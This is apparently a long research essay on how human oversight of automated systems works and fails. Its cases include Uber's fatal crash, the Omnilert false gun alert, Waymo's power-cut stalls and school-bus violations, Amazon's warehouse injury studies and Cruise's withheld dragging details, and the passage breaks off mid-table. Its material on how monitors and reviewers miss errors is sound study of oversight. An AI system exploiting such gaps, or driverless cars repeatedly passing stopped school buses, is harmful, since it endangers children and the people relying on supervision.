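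A person could probably have prevented this death. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond. But the operator had completed this route 73 times in self-driving mode, and she was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. About 23 minutes before the crash, she had looked away for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road without incident.

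Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and the other to record unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB found that the change removed a safeguard and gave the remaining operator more to do, including tasks that required looking away from the road.

Supervisors could have found the problem, since every car had a camera pointing at the operator, but they rarely watched the recordings. When they did, usually because someone had reported a colleague, they found violations. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy, retrained nine and dismissed nine. The company's self-driving unit had no safety department and no formal safety plan, and its head of operations was also its safety manager.

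The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It said Uber contributed by assessing risks inadequately, supervising operators poorly and failing to guard against their complacency. It also blamed Arizona's weak oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross there, which drugs may have influenced. Uber has since restored the second operator, limited operators to four hours a shift in the driver's seat, and installed a camera system that chimes when the operator looks away for several seconds.

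### The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

In Baltimore County, people caught the machine's mistake within two minutes, but police still handcuffed a student who had been eating crisps. They also handcuffed three of his friends, according to a lawsuit filed on 17 November 2026.

Two groups reviewed the alert, starting with Omnilert's own monitoring staff, who forwarded it. According to the lawsuit, as Matthews (2026) reports in *What is Omnilalert?*, the software had put the probability of a gun at 90%. Forwarding a doubtful image is understandable when the alternative might be a school shooting, but it means that the next reviewer sees mostly false alarms. Matthews reports that Maryland's inspector general for education found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the remaining alerts required a call to the police.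 So out of 10,000 flags, about 400 would reach the school district, and fewer than four would need the police. The other alerts were not all mistakes, because some showed replica weapons or objects worth a closer look.

The second group, which consisted of two district safety managers and a police department representative, cancelled the alert. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) describes a procedure in which only the district's safety department could validate an alert and call the police. Other administrators received alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes".

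It is hard to learn of a possible gun at your school and not act. The Banner reports that the principal opened the text message, watched the video, paused it to enlarge the image and tried to reach the safety staff. The principal then told the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The principal noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds.

The cancellation did not reach the people who sent the officers, even though ten of the alert's fifteen recipients worked for the police department and a police representative had helped to cancel it. Nobody at the precinct appears to have checked whether the alert was still active. The alert could reach the precinct through the principal, which was not part of the intended procedure, and the cancellation was not sent the same way.

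The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and training staff twice a year. The district said it would adopt the recommendations and has retrained its administrators. *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the four students, proposes a stronger fix. Cancellations would go automatically into the police dispatch system, and dispatchers would have to check an alert's status before sending anyone. This would work even if a frightened principal overlooked a text message.

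Neither proposal reduces the number of false alarms. Omnilert could do that by requiring a higher probability before it sends an alert, but the software would then miss more guns. The company already faces a lawsuit in which a student alleges that the software failed to detect the gunman's pistol in a fatal shooting in Nashville in January 2025. No court has ruled on the allegations in either case.

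### The San Francisco power cut

The reviewers at Kenwood had one alert to deal with, but Waymo's remote staff received a flood of requests during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. The power cut affected as many as 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Driverless taxis stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

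Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on one day. So many requests for confirmation arrived at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed replies added to the congestion. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* states that hundreds of cars stalled and that they blocked emergency vehicles.

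A self-driving car's request for human confirmation is a sensible precaution when one traffic light fails, but much less so when hundreds fail together, because every car then waits for the same few people to answer nearly the same question. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Better driving software might reduce the requests, but a manager could also have taken cars off the road when the backlog began to grow.

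Even if remote assistants had answered promptly, the streets might not have cleared. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some of the taxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to move them in a particular order. That is difficult if each assistant sees one car at a time. A company has to assign someone to look at the whole street, and has to do so before a power outage.

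### What the companies wouldn't tell Senator Markey

All seven companies refused to tell Senator Markey how often their cars need help on a normal day, when there is no power cut. His inquiry found that no federal standards govern how many remote staff a company needs, how quickly they must answer or what qualifications they must have.

Remote-assistance practices differ widely between companies. About half of Waymo's remote staff are overseas and need only a local driving licence. The other companies require an American licence, though Motional makes a few exceptions for people with disabilities. May Mobility reported a worst-case connection delay of half a second, while Aurora and Tesla gave no figures for delay. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, no research or federal standard has identified how much delay makes remote assistance, as opposed to remote driving, dangerous.

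The report treats frequent requests for help as a sign that a car is less autonomous than its maker claims. That may be so, but a car that asks too rarely could be more dangerous than one that asks too often. Outsiders would also need to know how long the cars waited for answers and how many answers were wrong. The published findings don't include these figures. They describe one wrong answer, about a school bus in Austin, which shows that such mistakes happen but not how often.

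In March, Senator Markey asked NHTSA to investigate (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Missy Cummings of George Mason University had already told Insurance Journal that the power cut showed the need to regulate remote operations (*Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025).

### Oversight as an excuse

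Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that most assume people can oversee algorithms in ways the evidence suggests they can't. Governments then use the promise of oversight to justify tools they could not otherwise defend.

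An ambulance service might want software to rank emergency calls. If tests show that the software ranks callers with strong accents too low, the service ought to reject it or have it repaired. But if the law accepts human oversight as a safeguard, the service can use the faulty software anyway and say that dispatchers are free to change any ranking. A busy dispatcher then sees a plausible list with no sign of which caller is ranked wrongly.

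Green wants agencies to have to show, before using an algorithm, that it is suitable for the task and that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public could then review and reject the agency's justification. This resembles the argument for a safety case, with the human overseer as one of the components that need testing.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can take the blame for an accident even when they had little control over what happened. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. By absorbing the blame, the operator protects the technology and the company behind it.

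The Uber case partly fits this pattern. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to bring criminal charges against the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, since she had been streaming a television show instead of watching the road, and the NTSB thought she could have avoided the crash. But punishing her did not change Uber's decisions to have her work alone, disable Volvo's automatic braking and design an alarm that sounded a fifth of a second before impact.

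### Where oversight has worked

Green and Elish make a strong case against relying on an overseer whom nobody has tested, but they don't show that oversight always fails. In Sweden's MASAI trial of more than 100,000 women, software sorted one group's mammograms by risk. One radiologist read most of them, and two read those with the highest risk. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in this group, compared with 5.0 under the usual system, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The false positive rate was almost the same, and the radiologists did 44% fewer readings.

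The trial measured how well people and software did together, so it doesn't show how many of the software's errors the radiologists caught. But it suggests why some arrangements work better than others. The radiologists had the original image and time to examine it, and they gave extra attention to the cases most likely to matter. The Kenwood reviewers also had a clear image, a simple question and the authority to cancel. By contrast, Uber's operator had to stay alert for hours to catch an event that almost never happened, and Waymo's staff had too many requests at once.

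These comparisons are only suggestive because the tasks differ in many ways. A company could get better evidence by planting errors, much as airport security inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them.

A driverless taxi company could test its remote assistants on recorded scenes whose correct answers it knows, with no moving car connected. It would show the software's suggestion to some assistants but not others, and randomly give them 3, 10 or 30 seconds to answer. It should run the test on both busy and quiet shifts. With 400 independent answers for each combination, it could estimate the error rate to within about five percentage points. If assistants caught 90% of the software's mistakes in 30 seconds but only 40% in 3 seconds, the company could count them as a safeguard for a car that has stopped somewhere safe, but not for one that is about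 to hit someone.

Planted errors would make mistakes more common, so staff would probably be more alert during the test than on an ordinary day. The company could correct for this by varying how many errors it plants and measuring how quickly the catch rate falls as they become rarer. It might also plant errors permanently, since a reviewer who finds something wrong every hour has a reason to keep looking.

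## Do organisations act on warnings that would cost them output?

When a reviewer or an instrument detects a danger, someone still has to decide whether to slow the work down. Supporters of monitoring AI systems while they are in use expect companies to correct the dangers they know about. Amazon and Waymo both received detailed warnings, Amazon from its own researchers and Waymo largely from a school district's cameras. The public record is detailed enough to follow what managers did next.

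### What Amazon's researchers found

In Amazon's robotic warehouses, wheeled robots carry tall containers of goods to workers called pickers, who take out the items customers have ordered. The containers often arrive back to back, so the robots set much of the pickers' pace. Most of what outsiders know about the company's research on pace comes from *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate HELP Committee under its chairman, Senator Bernie Sanders.

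Amazon began Project Soteria in 2020, after injury rates in the first months of the pandemic were unexpectedly 40% lower than the previous year's. Its researchers analysed more than 4 million data points on about 423,000 workers over 28 weeks, and tested 42 variables that might explain the fall. Injuries rose most clearly with the number of orders at a site, the number of items a worker handled per hour and the total weight lifted.

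Amazon had temporarily stopped automatically disciplining its slowest workers and allowed unlimited unpaid time off, and both policies also seemed to have helped reduce injuries. At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first written warning for slowness. Each additional 15 hours of flexible time off was associated with a 15% lower chance of a reported injury.

The team called this a causal analysis, but some of the causes could run the other way. A worker whose shoulder has started to hurt may slow down, get a written warning and only then report the injury. A worker with plenty of time off can rest a sore back at home without reporting it. Both patterns would make the two policies look more protective than they were.

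Project Elderwand, which began around 2021, looked at how many times pickers could repeat the same movement before they risked injuring their backs. The researchers put the upper limit at 1,940 items in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 per working hour. Pickers averaged 2,398, and at some sites they could exceed 3,000.

According to Elderwand's report, the limit would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders (injuries to muscles, nerves and tendons) by 19.1%. That number looks doubtful because going from 2,398 items picked to 1,940 is also a cut of 19.1%, so the researchers seem to have assumed that injuries fall in exact proportion to items picked. They also estimated that each additional 100 items raises the risk of injury by 0.7% to 0.9%. If those are relative increases, the limit would prevent only 3% or 4% of injuries.

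### What managers did with the findings

| Proposal | Amazon's response |
|---|---|
| Keep the pause on automatic discipline for slow work (2020) | Rejected it |
| Test more flexible time off at some sites (2020) | Rejected it |
| Discipline the slowest 3% of workers instead of 5% (2020) | Adopted it in October 2020, but later went back to 5% |
| Move pickers to another job for at least a quarter of the shift (2021) | Ran a pilot; Senate staff saw no evidence that it became permanent |
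| Leave 10 to 15 seconds between robots (2022) | Had another team review the idea, then dropped the planned pilot |
| Limit pickers to 1,940 items a shift (about 2021) | Tried out software to enforce the limit, but did not introduce it |

According to a Soteria report from August 2020, the first two rejections came because leaders wanted proposals that would reduce injuries "without negatively impacting rate/productivity". The team then calculated that pickers could go from 282 items an hour to 341 without more of them getting hurt, but only if Amazon also staffed its sites almost fully, increased unpaid time off more than sevenfold and issued far more written warnings. The Senate staff found no sign that Amazon tried this.

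The job rotation pilot is harder to explain, because it reduced output so little. At one warehouse in Washington state, musculoskeletal disorders fell by half. Pickers slowed from 300 items an hour to 260 at first, but by the end of the three months they were faster than when the pilot started. Results from one warehouse over one spring are weak evidence, but they seem to justify a larger trial.

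In 2022 Amazon's head of workplace safety asked Core AI, a team of economists, engineers and scientists, to check Soteria's work. Core AI found that faster workers were hurt less often. Those averaging 250 items an hour had nearly half the injury rate of those averaging 100. The team suggested that some workers had a "frailty" that made them both slower and more likely to be injured.

That may be true of some people. But Core AI couldn't follow individuals over time, so it couldn't tell frail workers from workers who were slow because they were already hurt. It also had no data on the rates workers were expected to reach, which are what Amazon controls. Neither team's correlations establish what would happen if everyone slowed down a little. The pilot with gaps between the robots would have tested this, but Core AI recommended stopping it.

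The Senate staff point out that Core AI's criticisms came two years after managers had rejected Soteria's first proposals, so the criticisms can't have been the reason for that rejection. Managers may have had other doubts in 2020. The staff obtained only eight internal documents about the research, and no emails or messages.

The researchers tested Elderwand's limit in a trial designed to measure disruption to the warehouse, with a sample they knew was too small to detect a change in injuries. An Amazon witness later testified that the software could not enforce the limit. That is a reason to reject the software, but it doesn't rule out the limit, because managers could have lowered the expected rate without any software. Amazon kept using hourly 30-second prompts to stretch or breathe, which, according to one of its own documents, had not reduced these injuries.

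### Amazon's answer

Amazon rejects the report as selective, outdated and factually wrong. According to GeekWire, it also complains that the report came from Sanders and not from the committee. Amazon's main argument is that if speed caused injuries, they would have increased as its deliveries got faster. Instead, between 2019 and 2023 its recordable injury rate in the United States fell by 28%, and the rate of injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day fell by 75%. Amazon says it delivers faster because it keeps goods closer to customers, not because it pushes people harder.

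Amazon says its economists found Project Soteria flawed and that the company never used the analysis. It describes Project Elderwand as a routine check in which forced breaks proved ineffective. It lists other improvements, such as adjustable workstations, better carts, and software that steers pickers towards shelves between mid-thigh and shoulder height, which it says reduced the cumulative force on the lower back by 5% on average.

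It also defends its targets, which it bases on what workers at each site achieve. It says the on-screen games, which staff called a way of speeding people up, are voluntary. It denies that its first-aid centres delay treatment or hide injuries, and says federal inspectors found only small clerical errors in its records. It says nearly all its North American fulfilment staff work in climate-controlled buildings. It also notes that the 135 workers whom Senate staff interviewed are a tiny fraction of more than 800,000.

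The two sides also compare Amazon with different employers. The Senate staff calculate that its warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. Amazon compares its large warehouses with other employers of more than 1,000 people, and points out that its delivery operations had an injury rate of 6.3, against 9.7 for the courier industry.

Amazon's best evidence is a case in Washington state, where the regulator had cited the company for ergonomic hazards. After six weeks of testimony, including criticism of Soteria, a judge threw out the citations and ruled that the regulator had not shown that the pace of work was hazardous. Amazon says the ruling was upheld on appeal, and according to the Senate report, the state planned to challenge it further. The judge heard both sides, which the Senate staff largely did not, but did not find that the pace was safe.

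The fall in injuries does not resolve the argument about pace either, because better workstations could have prevented more injuries than faster work caused. Injuries involving lost workdays also fell much more than injuries overall. Injuries may have become milder, or Amazon may have found light duties for more injured workers.

### Fewer severe injuries, more minor ones

An academic study, *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025), found a similar split, associating warehouse robots with 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones. It compared Amazon warehouses with and without robots, using data from more than 140 sites between 2016 and 2020, according to SuchScience's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*.

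Whether total injuries rise depends on the starting mix of severe and non-severe injuries. Suppose a traditional warehouse has 50 of each a year. The same percentages would give a robotic warehouse 30 severe injuries and about 89 non-severe ones, or 119 in total. The total falls only if about two-thirds or more of the original injuries were severe. Many people would accept more sprains in exchange for fewer broken bones, but a strain that recurs every shift can also end a person's working life.

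George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* attributes at least part of the rise to the pace of work. Non-severe injuries rose especially around Prime Day and the winter holidays, which supports this explanation because the robots are there all year while the rush is seasonal. The researchers also read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. Those at robotic sites found the work less exhausting but said expected pick rates were sometimes two or three times higher.

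This evidence is observational, and robotic warehouses may differ from older ones in their layout, goods or staff. The data also end in 2020, before many of the improvements that Amazon describes. An injury counts as severe only if it makes someone miss work, so a picker's back injury becomes non-severe if a manager finds them a desk job. When the news organisation Reveal reported injury rates 50% higher at Amazon's robotic sites, the company raised a related objection, that the recuperation time it grants had inflated the figures, according to Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020).

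Even so, three academics with no responsibility for running a warehouse reached roughly the same conclusion about pace as Soteria. Amazon had good reason to test slower work properly, even if it did not yet have proof.

### Waymo and the school buses

The first public warning about how Waymo's taxis behave around school buses came from a video. On 22 September 2025 a taxi in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove round the front of it, close to children who were getting off, and continued down the other side past the extended stop arm. *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures* (Wessling, 2025) reports that a local television station, WXIA, aired the footage. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October. Waymo's taxis were then driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) calls it highly likely that similar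 incidents had already happened.

By 20 November the Austin school district's bus cameras had recorded 19 school bus passing violations by Waymo taxis since the start of the school year. In one, a student was still in the road. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that five of the violations came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about software updates.

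The district asked Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times. In an email of 24 November, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), Tanya Topka of NHTSA asked whether Waymo had done so or planned to. Waymo refused the district's request. Pausing for two hours on each of 180 school days would have covered about 4% of the hours in a year, although those hours are busier than most.

Waymo chose to rely on new software, which it finished installing on 17 November. When it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, every affected car already had the update. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), taxis that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus would set off again before the bus had turned off its lights or folded in its stop arm. Waymo said that nobody had been hurt, and it believed that the update had made its cars better than human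 drivers around school buses (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). But the district reported another violation on 1 December (CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas*).

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. At about 7:55 a.m. an empty Waymo taxi met a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The taxi was the first vehicle to stop, but three cars in the next lane drove past the bus. The taxi sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The taxi then drove past the bus, as did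 the car behind it.

Five human drivers broke the law that morning, and the taxi broke it only after an assistant gave it the wrong answer. A better update to the driving software might not have helped. Waymo also needed a different rule for handling the answers, because a wrong "No" can kill a child, while a wrong "Yes" delays the taxi by a minute. For example, the taxi could wait until a second assistant has confirmed a "No".

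### Did the fix work?

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three-quarters of the cars Waymo owns. Most of the violations NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026).

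The update may still have reduced the rate of violations. The faulty software had been on the road only since 20 August 2025, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, so the count covers about three months before the fix and many more after it. If the taxis met three times as many stopped buses after the fix as before it, 60% of the violations would fall after the fix even if the update had halved the rate. Outsiders can't work out the real rate, because NHTSA has kept the total count confidential. Even halving the rate would be a poor result, because the recall was supposed to keep the cars stopped.

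Waymo says it has made "significant improvements" around school buses and has received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) could not verify the claim, and notes that a query is not a finding. Eight months without a citation is limited evidence of improvement, because schools close for the summer and many districts have no cameras on their buses.

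Waymo kept expanding in the meantime. At the time of the December recall, it was preparing to enter Las Vegas, Detroit, Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando (BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*). Waymo reportedly plans a fleet five times as large, which would break the rule five times as often if each car kept breaking it at the same rate.

Waymo has shown that it can withdraw from a place while it looks for a repair. It is keeping its taxis off freeways until it has a final fix for the closed-lane fault, according to *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026), although California had already required it to stay off them. The school district in Austin had no power to require a withdrawal and could only ask for one.

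### The safety engineer's lawsuit against Figure AI

Giving a warning can also put a person's job at risk. Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure AI, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, sued the company in federal court in November 2025. He alleges that he told executives the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that one had malfunctioned and cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. He also alleges that Figure weakened a safety plan after presenting it to investors, and dismissed him in September 2025, days after his most detailed complaints.

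Figure responded that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would show in court that his allegations were false. His complaint is one side's case, not a court's finding, so it can't count as evidence that Figure set a warning aside. Such disputes are hard to judge from outside because, when a head of safety reports to the executives whose schedule the warnings threaten, a dismissal for poor work can look the same as one for speaking up. A company could reduce this doubt by letting only its board dismiss the head of safety.

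### Normal accidents and high reliability

Some sociologists think better managers would make less difference than these cases suggest. Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that certain systems will eventually fail no matter who runs them. These systems are complex, meaning their parts affect one another in ways nobody planned or can easily see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning one failure quickly leads to the next because there is no slack in time or materials. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open while a light in the control room led operators to think it had closed.

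Perrow argued that adding safety devices doesn't necessarily help, because each one adds complexity. Managers also face conflicting demands, since handling surprises requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires central control and drilled responses. Perrow concluded that society should give up some technologies, including nuclear power.

The San Francisco power cut fits this theory fairly well. A cautious rule for dark traffic lights, a shared pool of remote staff and a citywide blackout were each manageable alone, but together they blocked the streets.

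Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts of the University of California, Berkeley, studied why serious accidents are rare on aircraft carriers and in air traffic control, even though both are complex and tightly coupled. They found that leaders put safety before output, trained constantly, had people check one another's work, and let whoever knew most about a problem make the decision, whatever their rank. In one well-known story, a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where it could have wrecked an engine. Officers sent all airborne aircraft to bases on land until someone found the tool. The next day they commended the sailor at a ceremony.

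Perrow's supporters answer that a navy in peacetime can do this because it loses no customers when it stops flying for an afternoon. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons, which ought to have been a good case for high reliability. He found a series of near-disasters and organisations that often failed to learn from them, and he sided mostly with Perrow, but none of those weapons ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion. Both theories are hard to refute, since Perrow's supporters can call a safe organisation lucky and their opponents can say that an organisation that had an accident was never highly reliable.

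The dispute matters less for Amazon and the school buses, because events in both cases were slow and clear enough for managers to understand. They had months to respond, and in Amazon's case years. Perrow did not count the Challenger accident as a normal accident, because engineers had warned of the danger and managers under pressure had overruled them. His theory implies a limit on how many dangers anyone will foresee, but it is no excuse for how a company responds to a danger its own staff have described in writing.

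### Which warnings get a response

Both companies responded to their warnings. Waymo rewrote its software, and Amazon bought better workstations and held more frequent safety meetings for new staff. Most of the changes they rejected would have slowed operations: fewer picks, gaps between robots, and no taxis at school hours. Companies seem much more likely to act on a warning when they can do so without losing output, or when somebody outside the company can compel them to.

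Amazon also wanted strong evidence before it would slow the robots down, but did not ask for equally strong evidence that the existing pace was safe. Boisjoly faced the same demand the night before the Challenger launch. A company can change this by deciding in advance that a warning will automatically trigger a restriction, as crossing an alarm threshold does, so that a manager has to justify lifting it.

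These cases, too, are a biased sample. Amazon could settle the dispute about pace with an experiment that randomly assigns some pickers to a limit of 1,940 items and leaves the others at the usual rate. If 6 in 100 pickers develop a musculoskeletal disorder each year, a one-year trial with about 6,600 pickers in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a 19% reduction. If the true effect is nearer 3.5%, each group would need about 210,000 pickers, and the company would do better to look for a more effective measure.

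Answering the broader question would require companies to log all warnings, including those that never become public. For each warning, the company would record the proposed response, how much output it was expected to lose, what managers decided and how long they took. Reviewers who had not seen the estimate of lost output would grade how serious the danger was. If managers acted on, say, 80% of the serious warnings that could be addressed with little effect on output, but only 30% of equally serious ones that would slow production, the lost output would be the most likely explanation. Few companies would publish such a log voluntarily, but a regulator could require it from those that ask to expand.

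## Do audits and penalties change what organisations do?

Outside auditors are supposed to press companies to act on warnings that are costly to act on and that they would otherwise ignore, but companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. Economists persuaded a regulator in India to try a different arrangement.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The state of Gujarat requires factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that this system had largely broken down. A proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees (then roughly $800), but factories reported paying 24,000 on average. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements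 they reported.

The researchers sent independent engineers to repeat the auditors' measurements, and found that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit. For particles from boiler chimneys, the auditors reported 7% of factories over the limit, while the engineers found 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, perhaps because a narrow pass attracts less attention than a very low reading.

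The experiment covered 473 factories and lasted two years. At about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers and the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a common pool. Engineers rechecked a random 20% of these auditors' readings on unannounced visits. In the second year, the most accurate of these auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate earned 35,000.

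Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit. Some audit firms worked under both the old and new rules at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the factories where the new rules applied. This suggests that the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest auditors.

The factories under the new rules also polluted less than the comparison group, by 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The average effect depends heavily on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts it almost in half.

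The regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit, so the dirtiest factories had the most to fear from an honest audit. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off utilities at about one factory in ten. The same audits might have achieved much less under a regulator that never acted.

The researchers made all the changes together, so they can't say which mattered most, although reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries. In a robot warehouse, the reform would probably work best for measurements that a second engineer can repeat, such as the distance at which a robot starts to brake. It would probably work less well for an auditor's opinions, such as whether managers listen to their staff, because nobody can recheck those in the same way.

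### Random inspections in California

The best evidence on physical injuries comes from government inspections. Regulators often inspect a workplace after a bad accident, and injuries would probably fall afterwards even without a visit, because the accident year was unusually bad. California avoids this problem by choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

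Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no damage to sales, employment, wages, credit ratings or firms' survival. At a workplace that would otherwise have 20 injuries a year, a 9% reduction prevents about two. That is a good result for one inspection, but about 18 injuries would still occur.

The same team later studied a federal programme that chose some of its inspections at random. The programme targeted workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. The researchers estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, again a reduction of about 9%.

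These studies measure the effect of an inspection as a whole, including any fine. In a 2012 study of Pennsylvania factories with 20 to 250 workers, Amelia Haviland and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the fine from that of the inspection. Injuries fell by about a fifth a year for two years after inspections that ended in a fine, but they found no such effect after inspections without one. The fine may have made managers take the inspector seriously, but inspectors also fine the sites with the worst hazards, where there is more to fix.

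### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 is one of the first tests of compulsory AI audits, although it covers software that ranks job applicants rather than physical AI systems. Since July 2023 the city has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools without a bias audit from the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law.

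For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers a few months later, spending up to 30 minutes on each. With some later additions from employers, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both. The number of audits grew afterwards, and *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports 116 found by November 2024, though with great difficulty.

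The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such software, and others may use it in a way the law doesn't cover. The law applies only when the software's output decides the matter alone, counts for more than any other factor or overrules other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software, and only the one that says it relies mainly on the score needs an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

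An employer also has a financial reason not to publish a bad result. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day per violation, or $547,500 over a year, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. Auditors compare how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio is 0.7, and under an American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. The software may be that fair, but several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to post it.

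DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 review in which the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of the law "ineffective". City officials found one problem in 32 published audits, whereas the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Enforcement relied on complaints, but 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department responsible. That department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of the software.

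New York's results count against this law but are weak evidence against audits in general. The employer decides whether it needs an audit, hires the auditor and controls where the report appears, so the law keeps most of the incentives that the Gujarat experiment removed. Even in that experiment, about a third of the factories filed no audit each year, often claiming that they were exempt, and the new rules made no clear difference to that share. A regulator that wants to audit warehouse robots therefore needs its own list of the sites that have them.

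### What Cruise told its regulators

The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023 is a case about penalties rather than audits. A driverless taxi hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. Its software had mistaken the impact for a minor collision with the side of the car, so it pulled over as programmed, at up to roughly 7 mph. It could have kept driving for up to 100 feet to find a place to stop, but it stopped sooner because it detected that something was obstructing a wheel.

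Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how the company had dealt with its regulators. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, and Cruise (2024) filed the resulting report with California's utilities commission. The report gives an unusually detailed account of the next day.

| 3 October 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3:45 a.m. | An engineer tells colleagues that the car moved again after the impact, apparently with the woman underneath |
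| 6:45 a.m. | Senior leaders discuss the dragging and decide not to correct the company's public statement |
| 10:30 a.m. | Staff brief NHTSA; the video keeps freezing and nobody mentions the dragging |
| 11:30 a.m. | Staff brief California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues driverless permits; nobody mentions the dragging |
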